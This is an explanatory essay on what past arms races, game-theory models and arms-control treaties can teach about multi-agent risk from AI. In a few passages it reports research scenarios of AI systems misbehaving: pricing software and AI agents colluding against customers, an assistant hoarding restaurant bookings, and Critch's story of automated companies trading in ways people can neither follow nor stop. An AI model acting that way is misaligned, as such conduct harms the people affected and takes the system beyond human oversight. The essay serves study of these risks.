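# Historical precedents for AI multi-agent risk: what past coordination failures can and cannot teach

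## What does it mean to say that AI's multi-agent risks have precedents?

A multi-agent problem is a bad outcome that results from how several actors interact, and it may be no single actor's fault or intention. For example, two countries in an arms race can both end up poorer without becoming safer, and fishing fleets can empty a sea that every captain would have preferred to keep full. Multi-agent risk from AI is the risk of such outcomes when the actors are AI systems, or the people, companies and states that build and use them. Most AI safety research has focused on a different problem, single-agent alignment, which means making one AI system do what its user or developer intends.

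Some researchers who want more work on interactions between AI systems argue that most multi-agent risks from AI are old problems that AI would speed up or make worse. That gives somewhat more reason to believe in these risks than in dangers nobody has ever met, and it means there are records to learn from. The same researchers acknowledge that old problems tend to have people working on them already, so these risks may be less neglected than other parts of AI safety, and extra effort may achieve less.

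Past arms races show that rivals can arm themselves into a worse position, but not how often this happens or how likely it is with AI. How much these precedents can teach also depends on how AI makes the old problem worse. If AI only makes things happen faster, the old remedies may still work if they are applied faster too. But if it removes whatever kept the problem in check, such as the hours a diplomat once had to telephone the other side, past cases may leave people less worried than they should be.

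### Whose interactions?

Discussions of multi-agent risk mix three kinds of actor, and a past case that fits one of them may fit another badly.

For the states and companies that build AI, the precedents are arms races, arms-control treaties and industries in which competition reduced safety. These precedents are close in one respect, because the actors have hardly changed. A government considering whether to outbuild a rival in AI is the same sort of body that once considered whether to outbuild a rival in battleships. The technology they are building may differ, however.

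Other precedents are for risks among the people and organisations that use AI, from households to banks and armies. Writers cite overgrazed pastures, bank runs and institutions that failed in a crisis. These risks don't require autonomous machines. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that catastrophic failures of cooperation could occur among humans assisted only by narrow but powerful AI tools.

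Finally, AI agents are programs that pursue goals with little supervision and interact with other such programs. Their nearest precedents are older automated systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws several case studies from these systems: the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour; pricing software at German petrol stations; and "dead hand" systems, meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation with little or no human decision-making.

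The step from past cases to AI agents needs the most argument. The programs in those cases were far simpler than today's agents, and most of the rest of the record concerns people, who can't be copied in large numbers as AI agents can. Clifton expects machine intelligence to change three things that matter in any negotiation: how believable a party can make its promises and threats, whether it can rewrite itself or build a successor, and how accurately it can predict the other side.

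### When would work on interactions matter?

Even with good precedents, the case for working on multi-agent risk depends on three conditions: no single AI comes to dominate, single-agent alignment goes well enough, and clever AI does not solve coordination problems of its own accord.

If one system quickly outgrew every other and took control, what happened next would depend on its own properties, and it would have no equals to interact with. Experts differ on how likely that is. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, worried less about a sudden takeoff by the first human-level system than about many interoperating agents acting too fast for humans to oversee. Clifton grants that a single dominant actor would make conflict less likely, at least once it was in place, but cautions that scholars of international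 relations have found it more complicated to judge how safe different distributions of power are. Even if one system did come to dominate, a race between the states building AI would take place first and could shape that system.

Alignment is more clearly needed, because skill at negotiating is of little use in an AI agent that does not act for its owner. But as Hammond and colleagues stress, agents that serve their owners faithfully can still come into conflict when the owners' interests diverge.

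The hardest of these to judge is whether clever AI would solve coordination by itself, and Clifton gives an example that shows both sides. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war costs each side *c*. Fighting is therefore worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust a simulator that estimates *p* correctly, they can instead award the territory by a lottery with those odds, and each saves *c*. With a territory worth 100, odds of 60 to 40 and a cost of 20, war yields 40 and 20 on average, while the lottery yields 60 and 40, and two sufficiently clever parties ought to see that the lottery is better for both.

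But the lottery removes only one of the three reasons the political scientist James Fearon gave in 1995 for why rational parties fight: the stakes cannot be divided, each side has private information and a motive to misstate it, and neither can bind itself to keep the bargain. A lottery deals with the indivisible territory, but it doesn't stop a country from exaggerating its strength before the simulation or refusing to leave after losing the draw. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems able to settle human conflicts may have more complicated conflicts of their own, much as adults can break up children's fights and still fall out with each other. So intelligence should help parties find bargains, but it is less clear that it helps them keep those bargains.

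### Three games and two further ideas

Writers who compare AI with past rivalries often use the language of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Three small games recur. The tables below show them with Clifton's numbers. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better. "Defect" means to break with the other player or take advantage of them.

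| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **A defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole (−2 points each). If both stay silent, they face only minor charges (−1 each). Each robber scores one point higher by confessing, whatever the other does. Both therefore confess, although both would have done better by staying silent.

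The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950. The players did not defect throughout, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). John Nash, who saw a draft of the report, replied that this did not make defection irrational in a single round, since repetition changes the game. Repetition matters for precedents because states and companies usually deal with each other more than once.

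| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can leave to chase a hare. Cooperation gives both hunters their best result, and neither gains by deserting a partner who stays. But a hunter who expects to be deserted should go after the hare. With these numbers, waiting for the stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 50% likely to stay. In the encyclopedia's version, where a shared stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, the partner must be more than 75% likely to stay. The hunt can therefore fail for lack of trust even though the players' interests barely conflict.

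| Chicken | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A defects** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and swerving counts as cooperating. Each wants the other to swerve, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The game has two stable outcomes in which one driver swerves and the other drives straight, but it doesn't determine which driver swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each drives straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. A driver can improve the odds of winning by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which commits them to driving straight, but if both drivers do this, they crash. Clifton fears that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could race to make such commitments first.

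Two quantities precisely distinguish the games. Clifton calls the gain from defecting against a cooperator "greed", and the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector "fear". Both are positive in the prisoner's dilemma, but only fear is positive in the stag hunt, and only greed in chicken.

The lessons of a past rivalry depend on which game the rivals were playing. The standard model of an arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, but Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, also modeled disarmament as a stag hunt, in which every state most prefers mutual restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the stag hunt model to AI and argues that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that each state would rather hold back if the other did. If that is right, inspection and reassurance could be enough to prevent a race. They would not be enough in a single-round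 prisoner's dilemma, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by building.

Payoffs also depend partly on what leaders believe, and leaders can overlook possible outcomes. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the consequences if only Britain built, only Russia built, or both did, and recommended building. It left out the possibility that neither would build. A historian who accepted the memorandum's analysis would record a prisoner's dilemma, or something like one, without knowing whether both sides would have most preferred that neither build.

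The security dilemma in Jervis's title arises when the measures one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, so that the other arms in turn. Bars on a family's windows don't make its neighbours less safe, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any country's coast, cut off its trade or isolate its colonies. The spiral can start even if no state wants conquest. The dilemma is weaker where defence is easier than attack, and where a state that is cheated can survive long enough to respond.

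An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that causes it, and it can arise without any rivalry. The usual example is a pasture open to every herdsman. Suppose ten herdsmen share it, and one more cow earns its owner 1 but does 2 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 0.2, and comes out 0.8 ahead, while the other nine lose 1.8 between them. Each herdsman keeps adding cows as long as doing so leaves him better off. A company that releases an unsafe AI system may be in the owner's position, but many of the people harmed do not develop AI and so have no systems of their own to withdraw.

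### From structural risk to a taxonomy of failures

By the late 2010s it was common to sort the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone employs a system for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that this leaves out harms that arise from the situation in which people act, and called for a structural perspective. Its opening example was the First World War. On a prominent account, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to turn a crisis into a general war even though the trains worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the structural perspective to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche, instead of asking who set it off. They also acknowledge that scholars still dispute how much the railways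 mattered, which is a reason to be cautious about using such cases as evidence.

AI can create structural risk by changing the situation people act in. Better tracking of missiles and submarines, for example, might make a nuclear state fear losing its ability to strike back and so escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI took part in the fighting. The situation, including competition between companies, can also change how people build AI. The Uber self-driving car involved in a fatal crash in 2018 detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that historians and social scientists should join the work on AI policy, since many of them study how bad outcomes come about without anyone intending them. They cited the Anti-Ballistic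 Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as encouraging examples.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) makes the idea more precise by describing robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to continue whichever actors carry out their steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one member wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who leads. His catastrophic example is an economy in which companies automate their management, outcompete those that do not, and end up trading among themselves in ways that people can neither follow nor stop, until the resources that human life depends on run out. He varies the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate to avoid falling behind, but the ending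 stays the same because competitive pressure keeps pushing companies in the same direction. A race to the bottom on safety works the same way, since a company that keeps its standards falls behind. Correcting one company or one AI system would therefore do little to stop such a process.

Critch suggests that readers who find his invented stories easy to imagine do so because the market forces behind them are familiar. That familiarity is reasonable support for the early steps in the stories. The last step, an economy that no longer needs people, has no precedent, and familiarity with markets cannot substitute for one.

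A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), calls Critch's concept essentially the same idea as the structural perspective. It cautions that structure is a way of looking at a risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident that also had structural causes. Any count of precedents by category therefore depends on how such cases are classified.

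Hammond and colleagues then turned from companies and states to AI agents, and sorted their failures into three modes according to the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal and still fail to reach it. Drivers all want to avoid a collision, and either side of the road will do, but a driver who keeps left is a danger among drivers who keep right.
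- **Conflict** occurs when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for one of them at no cost to the others. This is wider than the everyday word and takes in lawsuits and overfishing as well as war. The report's small example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later.
- **Collusion** is cooperation where others need competition. Rival petrol stations that keep their prices high together do so at the expense of drivers. With pricing software nobody need have planned it, because a program can learn that high prices pay.

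They also list seven risk factors that make failures more likely, including private information and feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another.

All three games in the tables above fall under conflict in this sense. Collusion is also a prisoner's dilemma, but one in which cooperation between the sellers harms their customers. Petrol stays cheap because each station is tempted to undercut the other. A remedy for one kind of case can therefore do harm in another. Regular contact, trust and reliable punishment for cheating may help two states to stop arming, but they also hold a cartel together.

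Some researchers already look to the historical record for AI remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between AI agents in simulated markets, describes how Idowu and colleagues matched human defences against collusion, including audits, sanctions and leniency for whistleblowers, to measures for AI systems. They also found gaps. It can be hard to tell which agent is responsible, and an agent's identity is less fixed than a firm's.

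The three failure modes may also change differently as AI systems improve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. The same improvements may worsen conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with the outcome people want.

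## Do arms races end in war?

Most arms races do not end in war. In the more careful counts, about a quarter of great-power disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with about a tenth of other disputes. Scholars disagree about whether arming helps cause these wars or states arm because they already expect to fight. If states arm only because they expect war, an agreement to arm more slowly would do little to prevent it.

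### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also did pioneering work on the mathematics of weather, began writing equations for the causes of war while he served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race follows two countries with stocks of arms *x* and *y*:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast a country's stock of arms grows. A country arms faster when its rival has more arms (*k* and *l* measure how strongly it reacts) and more slowly when it already has a lot, because arms are a burden (*a* and *b* measure how much this slows it). *g* and *h* stand for grievances, which push a country to arm regardless of how much its rival has. If *ab* is greater than *kl*, the two stocks settle at fixed levels. If *ab* is smaller than *kl* and both sides have grievances, the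 stocks grow without limit.

Suppose both countries start with no arms and have grievances of 10 and a burden of 2 (*g* = *h* = 10, *a* = *b* = 2). If each reacts with a strength of 1, both stocks reach 6.3 after a year and 8.6 after two, and then level off at 10. If each reacts with a strength of 3, with the same grievances and burden, the stocks grow without limit, reaching 17 after a year, 64 after two and 191 after three.

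A third country makes a stable outcome harder to reach. With a reaction strength of 1.5 and a burden of 2, any two of these countries alone would reach stable arms levels. When there are three, each country reacts to two rivals, whose combined effect of 3 exceeds the burden, so arms levels grow without limit.

Richardson's equations do not include war. He suggested that runaway arming could lead to it, but a critic told him that an infinite arms bill looked more like bankruptcy. Richardson replied that no state was known to have gone bankrupt that way, which is a fair answer but doesn't show how arming leads to war. He also described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they may not apply when leaders deliberate.

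The evidence for the model is thin. Richardson fitted it to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the model allows. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that spending can grow exponentially for other reasons. Each country's arms industry may push its budget up whatever the rival does, or both countries may be reacting to a third. Smith reports that most surveys of the research find little evidence that rivals' military budgets respond to each other in a stable way. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Some scholars reject the idea of action and reaction and explain armaments by domestic politics.

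### Counting the wars

*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) tested the link between arming and war on 99 serious disputes between great powers. For each dispute, Wallace fitted a curve to each side's military spending to smooth out yearly jumps, then multiplied the two growth rates. He counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

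Other researchers could not reproduce the index, and they objected that multiplying growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one country's spending grows by 20% a year and the other's by 2%, the product is 40, but if both grow by 6%, it is 36. Wallace had also counted each pair of opponents separately, so a war between two allies and three enemies could enter the data as six wars. Most of his supporting cases came from the world wars, and some of the pairs, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, started fighting when a world war was already under way.

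The political scientist Paul Diehl recoded the cases in 1983 to deal with these problems, and most of the effect disappeared. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) then tried different measures of an arms race on different lists of disputes and found a positive link every time. The table shows one of her combinations, Diehl's measure applied to a longer list of disputes.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
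|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample found similar rates of war after an arms race, but Sample had far more cases. If arms races made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in war rates as large as Diehl's about three times in ten, and one as large as Sample's about three times in ten thousand. Both calculations treat disputes as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is because the same few great powers appear repeatedly.

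The count also depends on timing. A 1911 quarrel between France and Germany would count as ending peacefully, although the two countries were at war three years later. Sample found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as peaceful involved countries that fought each other within five years. She also found that leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. Her work is good evidence that arms races and wars are associated, though at a much lower rate than Wallace reported.

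A correlation between arms races and war does not establish that one causes the other. Crescenzi and Diehl called for tests of whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, their 1998 reply to Sample. The link is direct if arming makes war more likely, as it could if each side reads the other's new weapons as a sign of bad intentions. It is indirect if arming works through something else, such as strengthening hardliners at home. It is spurious if something else, such as a territorial dispute, leads two states both to arm and to fight, and the arming does not add to the risk of war. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl reported in 2011 that the link depends on whether the states were already rivals. That finding is consistent with a spurious link, but also with arming being dangerous only between states that already distrust each other.

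All three counts begin with a dispute, so they don't measure whether arming prevents wars by deterring states from quarrelling, or whether it provokes quarrels. Still, the old advice to prepare for war if you want peace implies that disputes after an arms race should be less likely to end in war, and none of the counts found this.

Many wars also begin without an arms race. Richardson reviewed historians' accounts of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929 and found mention of an arms race in only 10. The most famous of these is the First World War, to which the failure of diplomacy in July 1914 also contributed.

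### Two races against an overestimated rival

In Richardson's model each country reacts to its rival's actual stock of arms, whereas real governments react to an estimate. In the stable example above, both sides settle at 10. If one country believes its rival's stock is twice its actual size, that country settles at 20, and the rival, reacting to a real build-up, settles at 15. If both make the same mistake, neither settles, and each adds 10 a year indefinitely.

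The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb from 1939 feared a German one, and at that point the fear was reasonable. Germany had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists, and it might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940. But when German Army Ordnance asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons, they said a bomb was possible in principle but would need great resources and could not be built soon. The army kept the work at laboratory scale, according to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, while Germany spent about as much on rockets as the United States spent on the bomb.

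DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?* shows how much larger the American nuclear programme was than the German one. The Manhattan Project employed 500,000 people and cost about $2 billion, while the German work involved fewer than a thousand scientists and had a budget of 8 million Reichsmarks. In today's money, that is roughly $24 billion against $24 million, a ratio of a thousand to one.

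*The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recounts that by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. The Americans did not know this and, for most of the Manhattan Project, raced alone while fearing a German bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, ordered an intelligence mission, Alsos, to find out how far the Germans had got.

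The project also continued after Germany's surrender had removed its original reason. The first test took place two months later, in July 1945. Until then, some worry remained that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a possibility the physicist Edward Teller had raised in 1942 and calculations had made look very unlikely. The imagined race with Germany also helped to start a real one, because the Soviet Union had far more reason to hurry once the United States had used the bomb.

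After Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's public relations staff played up the race with Germany, as the historian Alex Wellerstein describes in *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015). The race made a good story and seemed to justify the project. Historians who look for past races should allow for this, since a government that has spent heavily on a race has a motive to say it was close.

The "missile gap" of about 1960 was a mistaken estimate of Soviet missile numbers. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that such missiles were in mass production. CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the agency (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). The American defence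 secretary told the Senate that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

The table compares the forecasts in an American intelligence estimate of February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
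| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The Soviet Union kept testing its first long-range missile, the SS-6, so the analysts reasonably assumed that it would deploy the missile in large numbers. But Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model. Some evidence did point against a large deployment. An expert panel had expected 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959 but saw only 25, and concluded that the programme was not a crash effort. In February 1960 the CIA still had not identified a single launch site, and it had the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts on the question.

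The argument in Washington was partly about what to count. In January 1960 a new defence secretary told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build rather than what it could build. Senators suspected that someone had changed the method to get a more reassuring answer. The Air Force, which operated America's long-range missiles, believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and gave the highest forecasts for 1962 and 1963.

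Better intelligence, including satellite photographs, settled the matter. (Satellites later helped states check arms control agreements too.) A September 1961 estimate, published in the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the current figure for Soviet long-range launchers to between 10 and 25. It forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual figure was 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250. The same estimate put Soviet medium-range launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Europe, so the Soviet missile threat was real, but much of it faced America's allies.

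Belfield and Ruhl (2022) argue in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* that mistaken fears of this kind have led the United States to rush into military technologies it did not necessarily need. They call a build-up that does not suit a state's actual situation "suboptimal arming", a term from the political scientist Charles Glaser. But states have also underestimated their rivals. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, came years before most American analysts expected it. The German bomb and the missile gap show that governments can badly overestimate a rival, but two cases are too few to show that they usually do.

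### Races with a finishing line

Countries in Richardson's model can go on arming indefinitely. Some researchers expect the race to build advanced AI to have a finishing line, because whoever builds it first may gain a decisive lead. If so, the Manhattan Project may be a closer precedent than the naval and missile build-ups, and the main danger may be an accident caused by haste.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 for building a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* is the level of enmity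 between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers another team's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, and both choose the same safety level *s*, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the reduction divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and now it wins with a more dangerous system. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*). If *μ* and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%.

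The next table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| Maximum skill (*μ*) and enmity (*e*) | Teams know nothing about skill | Each knows its own skill | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

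Risk falls when skill matters more, because cutting corners on safety then helps a team less. It also falls when the teams mind losing less. Surprisingly, risk is always lowest when the teams know nothing about their own skill or each other's. A team that knows it is weak makes up for it by taking risks. When both teams know both skill levels, the leader cuts safety until the other team no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, so a narrow lead is the most dangerous.

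Better information did calm people down in the missile gap, when satellite photographs showed that the United States was far ahead. In the model, too, a leader with a big enough advantage can be safe and still win. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a later paper, notes that overestimating a rival can lead a competitor to put too much into capability and so raise the risk. Rivals may relax if they learn that they are far apart, but they may cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. A government that publishes proof of a close race could therefore make it more dangerous.

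Safety research can also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, shows why with a model in which two states decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. Suppose a state can deploy a modest version with a 5% chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 30% chance, and chooses the modest one. Researchers then halve the risk of the powerful version to 15%. If that persuades the state to switch, the risk it runs triples. Economists call this effect risk compensation. Had the researchers brought the risk down to 3%, the same switch would have made everyone safer. Risk compensation is a reason to consider how developers will respond to safety improvements, but hardly a reason to stop making them. It arises only where states were holding back from the riskiest versions.

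The same model leads to a different conclusion about close races from that of Armstrong and colleagues. When hostility is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state waits, and the shared risk rises if it catches up. But when hostility is high and the trailing state is only slightly behind, it cuts corners to get ahead, and the risk falls if it draws level. This matters for export controls and other policies meant to keep a rival behind, because a small lead over a very hostile rival could be worse than no lead.

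These results follow from assumptions about what the competitors want and know, and nobody has a set of past AI races to check them against. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* also leaves out bargaining, and it lets each team ignore harm to people outside the race. Its percentages are useful for seeing which changes raise or lower the risk, but they are not estimates of how large that risk is.

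### Is the competition over AI an arms race?

Smith defines arms races as lasting rivalries between pairs of hostile powers that lead them to compete to acquire military capability. The United States and China are rivals, and both want AI for their armed forces. But companies also build AI to sell to offices, hospitals and shops, and a better medical program in one country doesn't make the other less safe. However, the same chips and many of the same models also have military uses, so a rival can't easily tell how much of an investment is military.

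In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and Ruhl list AI among supposed new arms races, alongside space, cyber and hypersonic weapons. They accept that China and Russia are real threats and ask policymakers to examine each claim of a race before acting on it. People apply the label loosely even to nuclear weapons. An article in War on the Rocks objects to that use because the United States will not be able to make 80 plutonium cores for warheads a year until the 2030s, whereas it could make thousands a year during the Cold War.

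There is clear evidence that the United States and China are reacting to each other over chips. In 2022 the United States subsidised chip factories at home, barred the companies it subsidised from building the most advanced chips in China, and tightened controls on exports to China, partly to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. China has invested heavily in making its own. Total spending on AI is harder to interpret, for the reason Smith gives about military budgets before 1914. Competition between companies for customers could make it grow very fast in both countries even if neither government were reacting to the other.

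The two governments have also described their aims differently. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. A plan from China's State Council the following month was mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. If the plans reflect what each side is doing, the United States is racing for the most capable systems while China is more concerned with using AI widely, and Americans could be repeating the mistake they made about Germany. But public plans are weak evidence. Khrushchev's boasts made a small missile force look large, and a government could also use a modest plan to hide an ambitious programme. China could also change its aims in response to American talk of a race.

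People who oppose the competition often call it an arms race too. *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* (Saran, June 2026) reports on a collection of essays about the risks of seeking dominance in AI and the lessons of history. The label does some harm if it leads each government to assume that the other will never hold back. If the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, that assumption alone is enough to start the race.

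Better evidence would be how much computing power the two countries use to train the most capable models, how much they use to run existing ones, and whether either government changes course when the other does. In 1960 the CIA had forecasts of Soviet missiles but had not found a launch site. The forecasts improved once it knew where to look.

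## When have rivals agreed to hold back?

Rivals have seldom agreed to limit their weapons. When they have, each side could usually check on the other from a distance, or admit inspectors without revealing much else. Countries have mostly failed to limit weapons that are hard to check from outside and whose inspection would expose other secrets. Advanced AI looks more like those weapons than like the battleships and missiles that treaties did limit. The chips that run it may be easier to check, and much of the disagreement about AI treaties is over how much that would help.

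### Enough inspection, but not too much

Both sides in an arms race could save money by agreeing to stop. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a country can show that it isn't arming by letting its rival's inspectors go anywhere at any time. Neither side then has to trust the other, which leaves the question of why governments refuse such inspections.

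Coe and Vaynman's answer is what they call the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors learn more than whether a rival is complying. Someone who checks an air base for banned missiles also learns what else the base holds and how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by using what it learned to attack or arm than by keeping the agreement.

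To see how the model works with invented numbers, suppose an agreement is worth 10 to a state that stays unarmed. Arming secretly would cost the state 1 a month and have a one in ten chance each month of producing a weapon worth 50. A month of cheating then brings an average gain of 4 (a tenth of 50, minus 1). The state loses the 10 if its rival finds out, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the rival finds out at least 40% of the time. In 10% of months, the weapon appears and the rival learns of it anyway. To reach 40%, inspectors must catch the work in at least a third of the other months.

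If the state could arm twice as fast, with a 20% chance of success each month, the average gain from cheating would rise to 9, and inspectors would have to catch the work 87.5% of the time. Suppose any inspection that could catch cheating more than 60% of the time would also reveal enough to make a surprise attack worthwhile. The two states could still agree to limit the slower weapon, with a detection rate between 33% and 60%, but no level of inspection would be both reliable enough and safe enough to limit the faster one.

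The model implies that if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, the two sides could always reach some agreement, however tempting the weapon was, because a state that learned at once that its rival was arming would be no worse off than if it had never signed. It also implies that a complete ban can be harder to check than a cap, since one hidden bomb matters more to a rival with none than to a rival with a hundred.

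How easily an agreement can be monitored also depends on which activity it limits. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a bomb is a small job that could be done at any of a country's military bases, under the guise of testing ordinary explosives. Coe and Vaynman also expect agreements to be easier between open societies, whose newspapers already print much of what an inspector might find, or between rivals that both trust an outside body to inspect them.

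Iraq shows how hard that trust is to earn. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to restart them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. They wanted to enter the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also where Saddam Hussein lived. The office that concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

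Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without this trade-off, which is more than their evidence can support. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq kept inspectors out. But Iraq meant to resume its programmes, and the United States wanted Saddam gone, so they might have fought anyway.

The negotiations that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 are a cleaner test, because the same two rivals first failed and then succeeded over the same missiles. The missiles moved on trucks, often at night, so satellites couldn't track them. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and radar. In the second round the Americans proposed inspecting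 a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their army was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Both sides now thought the inspections posed little risk, and they signed the treaty.

Coe and Vaynman examine arms races, including those between the world wars, that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose these races for their variety rather than sampling from all arms races, so the trade-off may be less common in others.

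### Telling a weapon from a civilian product

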